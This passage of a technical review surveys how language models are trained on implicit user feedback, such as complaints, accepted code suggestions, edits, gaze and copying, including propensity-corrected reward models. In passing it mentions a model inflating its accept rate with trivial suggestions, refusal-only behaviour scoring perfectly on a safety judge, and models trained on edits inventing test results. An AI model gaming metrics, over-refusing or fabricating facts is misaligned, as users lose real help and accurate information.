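|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

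The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Imitating the logged answers, which came from older ChatGPT models, can't explain the gains, because Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9 when the researchers fine-tuned it directly on those answers.

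*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of signal with an overall score. A second model reads each reply and votes on whether the answer was good, bad or unclear. If the reply contains a usable correction, the second model also writes a short hint, which replaces the raw reply in the probability comparison. The system can update a personal assistant while people are using it, but the tests of this used simulated users.

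### Pairing disliked answers with better ones

Other methods turn users' complaints into preference pairs. The complaint identifies the rejected answer, and the developer has to get the preferred one elsewhere.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 search WildChat for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% of the multi-turn conversations contained at least one sign. GPT-4 agreed well with human annotators on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) but less well on dissatisfaction (0.50), even though the dissatisfied replies identify the rejected answers. GPT-4 then summarised what each user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to match. This produced 20,281 pairs of new and rejected answers, but nobody asked the users whether they preferred the new ones.

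*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on more than 10,000 conversations that WildFeedback labels as having a dissatisfied user. The researchers first warm the model up on 491 pairs in which a user disliked one answer and liked the revision. In the main training, the answer the user disliked serves as the rejected answer, and the model being trained writes the preferred one. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new preferred answers and training repeats. Keeping the rejected answers fixed is meant to stop the two answers in a pair from becoming so similar that the pair teaches little, which happens when both come from the same improving model.

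Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. In the version that uses replies, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites an answer using the user's reply. A reward model discards rewrites that score below the original, and DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs of original and rewritten answers, together with a summary of each user's past preferences. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, but they kept the users' messages, so some complaints may refer to faults that the new answers don't have.

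All three methods improved their models. To show how much the users' replies contributed, the table compares each method with a control, which is similar training that didn't use those replies. For WildFeedback and DRIFT, the control is training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judges the answers. For Jin and colleagues, it is training on answers that Llama rewrote from scratch. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

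| Study and model | Test | Before | Control | With users' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Phi 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, DRIFT 7B | WildBench | 48.7 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, DRIFT 14B | WildBench | 55.1 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin and colleagues, Llama 8B | WildChat UserEval | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |

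The control accounts for at least half of the improvement in every row, and it did better than the real complaints for the larger DRIFT model. WildFeedback's advantage is small but fairly consistent. It beat UltraFeedback on AlpacaEval by 1.3 to 4.3 points in five of six comparisons, which covered three models and two ways of generating the answers.

### Why the results differ

Many LMSYS users came to test models, while WildChat users mostly brought tasks of their own. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise in LMSYS were of lower quality than average (0.18 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). In WildChat, such requests were slightly better than average, so praise is a more useful label there. Users in both collections were also reacting to models that are now years old, and some of their complaints concern mistakes that newer models rarely make.

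Filtering matters at least as much. SDPO doesn't detect feedback itself, but its training conversations came from WildFeedback, where GPT-4 had selected those that contained feedback. When Kleine Buening and colleagues used a random sample of WildChat instead, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its mathematics and coding score dropped slightly below its starting level. Jin and colleagues' method depends even more on filtering, without which the gain on their user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The reward model that does the filtering was trained on other data, which means that much of the method's success depends on labels these users didn't provide.

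The choice of test explains only some of the remaining differences in results. On WildBench, Liu and colleagues' rewrites did worse than their control, but DRIFT improved. The rewrites add what the user asked for later, which can conflict with a detailed original request. DRIFT relies mainly on the fact that the user disliked the answer. Its results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues hid the complaint from the model while it wrote the preferred answers.

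The content of a reply seems to help most on tests of what a particular user would want. On AlpacaEval, which uses the same standard requests for everyone, it added only half a point to Llama's score over rewriting from scratch. It added almost six points on WildChat UserEval, where an AI judge reads a user's earlier conversations and predicts which answer that user would prefer. Ten people recruited by Jin and colleagues also compared 50 pairs of answers each, and preferred the trained model's answers to the original Llama's about 73% of the time. Like the AI judge, they were judging on behalf of the WildChat users, who never saw the new answers.

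## Labels read from accepting, editing, scrolling and looking

Users also react to a model's output without writing to the model, such as by accepting a code suggestion or scrolling to the end of an answer. Accepting a suggestion is at least a decision about it, but scrolling is only a by-product of reading, so the developer needs other evidence to tell whether it means approval.

### Accepting a suggestion

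Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI model, called Tab, that predicts what the programmer will do next. The editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on what users accept and reject.

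Unwanted suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose it should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's example gives the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

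0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

When the probability of acceptance, p, is 0.4, a suggestion has an average reward of 0.15, which is better than the 0 for silence. When p is 0.1, the average reward is −0.15, so silence is better. The same method works for any threshold t if an accepted suggestion scores 1 − t and a rejected one scores −t, which makes the expected reward p − t.

The threshold also sets how many rejections one acceptance offsets, which is three at 25% and nine at 10%. The developer has to choose this ratio, because accepting and rejecting don't reveal how much an interruption bothers people. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and whether the model can jump to another place in the code.

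The training method, called a policy gradient, doesn't require anyone to calculate p. It takes the suggestions that users saw and changes the model's parameters in this direction:

average of [reward × gradient of ln P(suggestion | code)]

The gradient is the change to the model that would make a given suggestion more likely. Training therefore makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, with a third as much weight on each rejection. In this simple version, showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it has no direct effect. The model still learns to show nothing, because when rejected suggestions lose probability, some of it moves to that option.

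The average must cover suggestions from the current version of the model. After an update, the logs contain suggestions the new version would no longer make and no reactions to its new ones. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect on-policy data before the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive at the average rate. Cursor has since extended real-time training to Composer, its coding agent.

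The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Jain doesn't give the accept rate, but if it was 30% before, users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model and rejected 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 303 and reject 487. On these figures, the training mainly removed unwanted suggestions, as the reward was designed to do.

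Other companies leave the main model unchanged and add a small second model that hides suggestions the user will probably reject. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters in JetBrains' code editors, where users accept about 31% of the suggestions they see. The filters raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, but these falls were not statistically significant in tests with 157 to 278 users per language.

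A larger test, with about 3,500 users, evaluated a model that decides whether to request a suggestion. The model raised the accept rate by 2.7% but lowered the share of code that came from suggestions by 2.4%. A model could also raise its accept rate by suggesting little except closing brackets, so a higher accept rate alone is weak evidence that a model has become more useful.

### What counts as a rejection

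Users accept a suggestion by pressing Tab but often reject one by doing nothing, so the developer has to decide how long to wait before counting a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified software reports a rejection if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore also reports a rejection when the user is still reading the suggestion after 10 seconds or has stopped to answer the phone.

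The table applies this rule and two JetBrains rules to the same behaviour. JetBrains gives ignored and dismissed suggestions the same label when training its filters. It also tracks a cancel rate, which counts only active dismissals because they are more likely to mean the suggestion annoyed the user.

| What the programmer does | RLinf's label | JetBrains' training label | JetBrains cancellation? |
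|---|---|---|---|
| Presses Tab after 4 seconds | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| Presses Tab after 12 seconds | Rejected | Accepted | No |
| Keeps typing | Rejected | Rejected | No |
| Presses Escape | Rejected | Rejected | Yes |
| Presses Tab, then deletes the code | Accepted | Accepted | No |

These choices can change what a model learns. Suppose users would eventually accept 30% of one kind of suggestion, but take more than 10 seconds for a fifth of those acceptances. Under RLinf's rule, the recorded accept rate would be 24%. With the reward from Jain's example, the model would learn to stop making these suggestions, because 24% is just below the threshold. Long suggestions would probably be affected most, since they take longest to read.

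RLinf's results don't show whether the rule works in practice. The team did not have enough real users, so another AI model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, which shows that the software can improve a model when the reward is a considered judgement of every suggestion.

The last row of the table is a problem for all three rules. People sometimes accept a suggestion because it is convenient to have something to correct, and the label does not record what they do with the suggestion afterwards.

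### Learning from edits

An edit shows what the user wanted instead. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues used edits to adapt a writing assistant to its user without retraining the model. Their method, CIPHER, keeps written notes on the user's preferences:

1. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar past requests and the preferences it noted for them, such as "bullet points, brief".
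2. A language model combines these notes into one description and writes a draft to fit it.
3. The user edits the draft. The system measures the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version.
4. If the distance is above a set limit, the language model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and the system stores it. Otherwise, the system stores the description it has just used.

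Across 200 requests, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. However, GPT-4 played the user, with a hidden list of preferences for each type of document. In a small test with people, seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries to those of the best competing method in 11 of 15 pairs. Three other people edited its drafts, but followed preferences the researchers gave them. None of these tests involved people editing their own work to suit themselves.

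CIPHER has the advantage that users can read and correct the stored descriptions. They can't do that when a developer trains their edits into the model's parameters. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) examined this second approach in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* and point out that a single edit can serve as three kinds of label. The model can imitate the edited text, learn from a preference pair in which the edited text beats the draft, or learn to reduce the edit distance.

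The best way to train on edits depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. If a user fixes only the worst sentence, a model that imitates the result also learns the faults that remain. Using a preference pair requires only the safer assumption that the edited text is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference pairs, separately and together, on edits from simulated users. Thorough users applied all of their preferences when editing, and partial users applied only some. The table shows how much a thorough user had to edit after training, measured as edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better.

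| How the model used the edits | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As expected, imitation did little for summaries when the training edits were partial. Preference pairs worked well for emails but made summaries worse than no training did when the edits were thorough. Using both was by far the best method for summaries but no better than preference pairs alone for emails, so a developer would have to test the options on each task.

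Edit distance is also a poor measure of how serious a fault was. Correcting the day of a plumber's visit from "Tuesday" to "Thursday" may change only one token, while making the greeting friendlier can change several.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the ECHO pop-ups, trained a code completion model on the work of programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the editor requests a suggestion, Echo records the code on either side of the cursor. It tracks the gap between them until the programmer changes the surrounding code or moves to another file, then treats the code in the gap as the right answer, so it doesn't need to label suggestions as accepted or rejected. A larger language model cuts this code down to the part that would have been useful at the time of the request. Some training examples are empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing, but too many of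 these made it overly cautious.

Over five months, while the team refined the process, the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so hiding weak suggestions can't explain the whole improvement. Both figures also rose among users outside the company. But the main comparison is between different months, so other changes to the product or its users may have contributed.

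The code a programmer leaves behind isn't always good. Dong and colleagues warn that it may be a temporary workaround. It also includes any suggestions the programmer accepted, so a bug the programmer missed in one of them can become a training target.

Edits may contain information that was not in the model's input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied this with data from a product that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the input does not support. A clinician might, for example, add a test result that was missing from the input. A model trained to produce the edited note from the same input cannot derive the result, so it learns to make up plausible ones.

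To measure the damage, the researchers used a public collection of hospital records and had GPT-5.5 simulate edits based on summaries that clinicians had written. They trained three small models on the edited summaries. The models' own summaries became more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a 1-to-5 scale. When the researchers removed additions that the records did not support before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful.

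Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for 10 hospital admissions. In eight cases, they found the original models' summaries better supported than those from models trained on unfiltered edits. Summaries from models trained on filtered edits were at least as well supported as the original models' summaries in nine cases.

The filter depends on another AI model. In one sample, that model agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported an edit. It was much worse at telling general improvements from one clinician's personal style, matching the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, though the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. A developer who wants to train one model for everybody may therefore struggle to remove personal preferences from the edits.

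### Mouse movements and gaze

To learn what people's mouse and eye movements meant, since these don't directly show a judgement, Chang and colleagues also asked which answers they preferred. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 crowdworkers who chose topics from Wikipedia and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. In 695 pairwise tasks, the workers said which of two models' answers, shown side by side, they preferred. The researchers used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking.

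The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the workers' choices. Its inputs included how far into each answer the worker read and how long they spent on it. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and were more likely to finish it. The researchers could establish this only because the workers had stated their preferences. Without those labels, a long reading time might equally have meant that the answer was confusing.

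The accuracy of 64% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful inputs using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. With all the inputs, accuracy was 61%, still better than with text alone.

They also tested whether these predictions could improve language models. They trained eight small models with a version of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gains over the same models before DPO, each with a standard error of about 0.05.

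| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Gain in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Reward model with gaze, no mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Reward model with mouse, no gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Reward model with mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' explicit choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |

Mouse data without gaze produced nearly three times the gain from text alone, although 0.35 points is still small on a 10-point scale. The gain was even larger than that from the workers' explicit choices, from which the reward model had learned. That comparison is uneven because the explicit choices came without any measure of confidence and the researchers had to use a different version of DPO for them.

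Adding gaze made the reward model slightly more accurate but roughly halved the gain from training. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model with both signals learned from noise in the webcam data, which made long answers worse. The difference in accuracy was also small enough that it could be due to chance. Accuracy counts every comparison equally, whereas this training method relies most on the confident predictions, so similarly accurate reward models can have quite different effects.

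The human check was small and did not test the most successful version. Crowdworkers rated one model's answers to 30 prompts before and after it was trained on mouse and gaze data combined. They gave the trained model a higher overall score 37% of the time and a lower one 15% of the time. Asked directly which answer was better, they chose the trained model's 50% of the time and the original's 37%. Only the AI judge measured the 0.35 gain from mouse data without gaze.

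The mouse data were informative partly because of the website's design. Long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the mouse over an answer and scroll to finish reading it. With short answers, the mouse and gaze data were only weakly correlated, and the reward model relied more on gaze. The results may not apply to a chatbot that shows one answer on a full page, or to a phone.

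The workers were almost certainly aware of being recorded, because they began each session by calibrating the eye tracker with their heads inside a green box on the screen. People who don't know they are being recorded may read differently, so the study can't show how well the method would work on them.

This reward model is also less practical than an ordinary one because it needs a reader's movements as input. In each round of training, the developer would have to show the new answers to people and record their movements again.

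Laboratory equipment gives cleaner gaze data. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used a dedicated eye tracker to record 24 people reading pairs of answers. The readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers. This is compatible with the finding that people spend more time on answers they like, because the preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer, and a reader can spend less time on each word but more time on the whole answer.

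The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked, so the study compares one group's reading with another group's preferences. The researchers did not train a reward model on the recordings.

Earlier work on gaze-based reward models used predicted gaze instead of recording users. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), a model predicted how people would read a text, and adding these predictions improved some reward models. But the predictions depend only on the text, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular user liked an answer. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared predicted gaze with their recordings and found that the differences between preferred and rejected answers were weaker in the predictions. For answers on which all the readers had agreed,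 the predictions showed no significant difference.

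## Turning sparse, self-selected signals into a reward model

Users don't rate, copy or complain about most of a chatbot's answers, and those who do react are not a random sample. A developer training a reward model on these signals has to decide what it means when nobody reacts. One approach is to estimate how likely users are to react to each kind of answer and correct for it, but this works only if the estimates are right.

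### How rare the signals are

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one, according to Han and colleagues. Thumbs ratings are somewhat more common. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only 2% of their conversations contained a rating.

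The 1–3% estimate for thumbs feedback that Chang and colleagues cite comes from a blog post, tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026). The post gives 1–3% first as a share of interactions and later as a share of users, and it doesn't link the number to any study.

The share of users who give feedback can be much higher than the share of messages that receive it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analysed conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3, an earlier Meta chatbot. In that data, 31% of users rated at least one message and 19% of conversations contained a rating, but fewer than 5% of the bot's messages had one. These users had agreed to share their data for research, so they may have been unusually willing to give feedback.

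Signals from ordinary behaviour are much more common. In the Google study, an AI model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumb rating. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones.

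Hong and colleagues also counted 756 cases of "skimming", in which the user replied too soon to have read the answer properly. A reply counts as skimming if it comes within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, which is 15 seconds for a 100-character answer. They set these limits by studying skimmed answers that came before a dislike, so the rule applies to all users but is based on the few who click the button.

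A more common signal can be less informative. Users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, rate fewer than 2% of its reports, so *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) measures success by clicks on links instead. Reports that an AI judge rated high quality had an average click-through rate of 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for those it rated low quality. The difference is small, so a single click is weak evidence that a report was good.

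### Why silence is not dislike

The simplest way to train on this data is to label every answer that got a positive signal as liked and every other answer as disliked. Han and colleagues label Love reactions this way, which makes sense for predicting reactions but not for measuring satisfaction, because most of the "disliked" answers may be fine. In the BlenderBot study, crowdworkers judged 82.5% of 6,207 messages that users had not rated to be good, with three workers voting on each message. Crowdworkers may not judge as the original users would, but the share is far too high to treat a missing signal as dislike.

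Leaving a conversation is just as hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues say chat logs contain little praise because satisfied users often just leave, but tianpan.co advises developers to assume that someone who asks one question and leaves has given up. Some users leave satisfied and others give up, and their logs can look identical.

The answers that get signals also differ from the rest, which causes selection bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that thumbs ratings may over-represent very helpful and very bad answers. Meta's Love reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users bond with the AI. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, notes that people doing some kinds of task may be more critical than people doing others. The study therefore also used an AI model to judge whether the assistant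 had completed each task.

A developer could instead ignore the silent cases and train only on explicit ratings. Hong and colleagues did this with about 17,000 rated answers, split almost equally between likes and dislikes. Their reward model correctly predicted 77.2% of user reactions on a balanced test set. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 75.3% without special training.

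However, the test set also contained only interactions that users had reacted to, so this accuracy may not hold for users who don't react. In a small blind test, five experts compared answers and 83% of the time preferred those the reward model had labelled good. This is some evidence that the model has learned more than the habits of users who react.

Developers can also reweight the ratings. tianpan.co suggests comparing people who rate answers with all users on characteristics such as how long they have used the product and what they use it for. If newcomers make up half of users but only a tenth of raters, each newcomer's rating would count for more. This corrects only for characteristics the developer can measure, and newcomers who rate answers may still differ from those who don't.

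### Dividing by propensity

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write an observed signal as a product:

Y = Y* × T

If the signal is copying, Y is 1 when the user copies the answer and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user would copy an answer they liked. The user copies the answer only if Y* and T are both 1, and the developer sees only Y. The propensity is the probability that T is 1.

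Users often copy facts from a chatbot's answers into a document but rarely have a reason to copy its small talk.

| | Factual answers | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 800 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 60% | 5% |
| Copies | 420 | 40 |
| Copies divided by the true propensity | 700 | 800 |
| Copies divided by propensity, if the developer mistakes 5% for 10% | 700 | 400 |

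Copy counts alone make the factual answers look about ten times better than the chat replies, although more users liked the chat replies. Dividing each count by its propensity recovers the true number of users who liked each type.

A reward model also has to learn from disliked answers, and the same correction can supply them. Only one satisfied user in 20 copies a reply, so each copy counts as 20 likes. The method counts uncopied replies as dislikes, so each copy also subtracts 19 dislikes to cancel those wrongly assigned to the 19 satisfied users who didn't copy. The 40 copies therefore give 800 likes, and the 960 uncopied replies give 960 − 760 = 200 dislikes, which is correct.

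Such large weights make the result noisy. The number of chat copies would typically vary by about six in either direction by chance, and each copy represents 20 satisfied users, so the estimate of 800 has a standard error of about 124, compared with 26 for the factual answers. Even if the developer knew both propensities exactly, the corrected numbers would rank the two kinds of answer wrongly about one time in five. More data would reduce this noise, but rarer signals require more of it. If 70% of Meta AI's messages satisfied users, each Love reaction would have to represent 700 satisfied users.

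More data would not correct a wrong propensity estimate. If the developer thinks that 10% of satisfied chat users copy, the estimated number of satisfied users falls to 400 and the factual answers look better again. A much smaller error has the same effect, since any assumed propensity above about 5.7% reverses the order. The copies rule out a propensity below 4%, which would imply more than 1,000 satisfied users, but any value from 4% to 100% fits them.

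Some differences in how often people copy replies do little harm in RLHF, because training usually compares answers to the same prompt. If satisfied users copy 5% of the time whichever reply they get, the better reply still gets more copies on average because it satisfies more users. The danger is greater when people copy one answer more often than another for reasons other than quality. For example, if people copy a numbered list more often than an equally good paragraph, as they may, the reward model would learn to prefer lists.

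Researchers developed this kind of correction for search engines. People are more likely to click on results near the top of the page, even when a lower result is more relevant. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, corrected for this position bias with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. If users look at the fifth result a quarter of the time, a click there counts four times. They did not treat a missing click as evidence that a result was irrelevant. To estimate the probabilities, they proposed a small experiment that randomly swaps lower results into the top position. A result is equally relevant wherever it appears, so a systematic change in clicks must come from its position.

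A chatbot developer can't do quite the same. Moving the copy button for randomly chosen users would show how much its position affects copying, but not how much more often satisfied users copy facts than small talk, because the developer can't turn a factual answer into small talk while keeping users equally satisfied.

### How ImplicitRM learns both quantities

ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to learn both preference and propensity from the same logs. It sorts cases into four groups. If the user copied the answer, the case must belong to the positive and active group. Otherwise, it could belong to any of the other three, so the method gives each of those three groups a weight.

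Let p be the estimated probability that the user likes the answer and t the estimated propensity. The probability of no copy is 1 − pt, which gives these weights for an uncopied answer:

positive and passive = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

negative and active = (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)

negative and passive = (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The actual method also adds a tiny constant to each. The table shows the weights for the example above, using the true values of p and t.

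| Group | Likes the answer | Would copy a good answer | Weight if factual answer uncopied | Weight if chat reply uncopied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | 0.21 | 0.20 |

An uncopied chat reply still has a 79% chance of having satisfied the user, compared with 48% for an uncopied factual answer. The absence of a signal is stronger evidence of dislike in tasks where satisfied users usually give one.

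The weights then replace the missing labels in two losses. Let w be the combined weight of the two positive groups and v the combined weight of the two active groups. Both are 1 for a copied answer.

preference loss = −[w ln p + (1 − w) ln(1 − p)]

propensity loss = −[v ln t + (1 − v) ln(1 − t)]

For an uncopied chat reply, w is 0.79 and v is 0.01, so the preference loss is lowest when p is 0.79 and the propensity loss when t is 0.01. Across copied and uncopied replies, the targets average 0.80 and 0.05, the true values.

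Training works as follows:

1. A language model, which stays unchanged throughout, converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. Two small neural networks read this list. The preference network estimates p, and the propensity network estimates t.
3. The system calculates the group weights from these estimates and from whether the user copied the answer.
4. It holds the weights fixed while adjusting each network to reduce its own loss.
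5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the improved estimates, and stops when performance no longer improves.

The developer then uses the preference network as the reward model.

### What separates preference from propensity

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group weights are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would calculate if every user's true preference were known. But the weights come from the method's own estimates of p and t, so the theorem doesn't show that training will find the correct weights.

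Suppose the networks wrongly estimate that users like 40% of the chat replies and that the propensity is 10%. These estimates predict a copy rate of 4%, which matches what the developer observes. The method then counts 360 of the 960 uncopied replies as liked. Adding the 40 copied replies gives 400 liked out of 1,000, so the preference estimate stays at 40%. The propensity estimate also stays at 10%, because 40 of those 400 replies were copied. Training therefore doesn't correct either estimate.

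When data contains some positive labels and no negative ones, a missing label can reflect either a low chance of being positive or a low chance of being labelled, called the propensity. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) points out this ambiguity and therefore adds assumptions, such as that propensity depends on only some of the available information. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) assumes that preference and propensity each follow a simple formula called a logistic model. Even then, the data can identify the two functions but not which one is preference.

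ImplicitRM has no comparable restriction. Its two networks have the same design and read the same input, and swapping them leaves the combined loss unchanged. At the start, they differ only in their random initial settings. If they started identical and trained at the same rate, they would receive identical updates, and both would tend towards 0.20 for the chat replies, the square root of the 4% copy rate.

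The language model in step 1 may help in practice. By default, Wang and colleagues use one that other developers had already trained as a reward model, so the numbers it produces probably contain information about what people like. That information can't explain all of ImplicitRM's success, because the method also beat the simple approach of treating silence as dislike when they used ordinary Qwen3 and LLaMA2 models. It also doesn't determine which of the two networks should learn preference.

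A developer could estimate the propensity using outside information, for example by asking a random sample of users whether they liked a chat reply. If 80% said yes and 4% of all users copied the reply, the propensity would be 5%. About 1,000 responses would measure the 80% to within roughly 2.5 percentage points. This brings back the explicit questions that passive labelling is meant to avoid, but the developer would need far fewer of them. People who ignored the survey could still bias the result, and changes to the product could make the estimate outdated.

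### How well ImplicitRM performs

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with explicit ratings. They turned the ratings into positive and negative labels, then hid the negative labels and some of the positive ones to imitate implicit feedback. They compared the reward models' scores with the full set of labels using R², where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than giving every answer the average score.

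They also used some of the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and had another AI model judge how often it responded safely to harmful requests. The table gives R² for the three datasets and the percentage of safe responses for the three safety tests. The best alternative varies by row.

| Test | Silence counted as dislike | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
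| HelpSteer (helpfulness), R² | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality), R² | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm), R² | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench, safe responses | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| StrongReject, safe responses | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| WildGuardMix, safe responses | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

ImplicitRM came first in every row and in all three safety tests with a second language model, Qwen3-4B. Its lead over the best alternative is much smaller than its lead over counting silence as dislike. However, another method, SelectMix, had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

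Wang and colleagues motivate their method by observing that users copy facts more readily than conversation, but their simulation leaves out this bias because it hides positive labels at random, regardless of the kind of prompt. When every good answer has the same chance of losing its label, the raw signals still tend to rank answers correctly, and the main error is that the scores are too low. R² penalises low scores even when the ranking is right, so some of ImplicitRM's advantage may come from correcting the scale.

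The researchers also froze the propensity network, which lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that propensity varies between answers. But among the good answers in this simulation, propensity didn't vary by prompt, so R² may have fallen only because the network was frozen at a wrong value.

The simulated signals were also common by the standards of real products. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of positive answers that kept their label, they went no lower than 10%. At that level, ImplicitRM had its largest lead over a model that counted silence as dislike, with an R² about 0.65 higher on UltraFeedback. The lead fell to about 0.10 when 90% of positive answers kept their label. The larger lead at 10% is encouraging for rare signals, but Love reactions are far rarer than the signals tested.

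A different weakness of the safety results is that the AI judge counted refusals as safe, and the researchers did not report whether the trained models remained helpful. A model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The training labels also came from ratings of how harmful each answer was, whereas signals from real users can favour harmful answers, as when users in chat logs praised models for going along with improper requests.

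A better test of the correction would hide 40% of the good factual answers and 95% of the good chat replies, then check whether the method still ranked the two kinds correctly.

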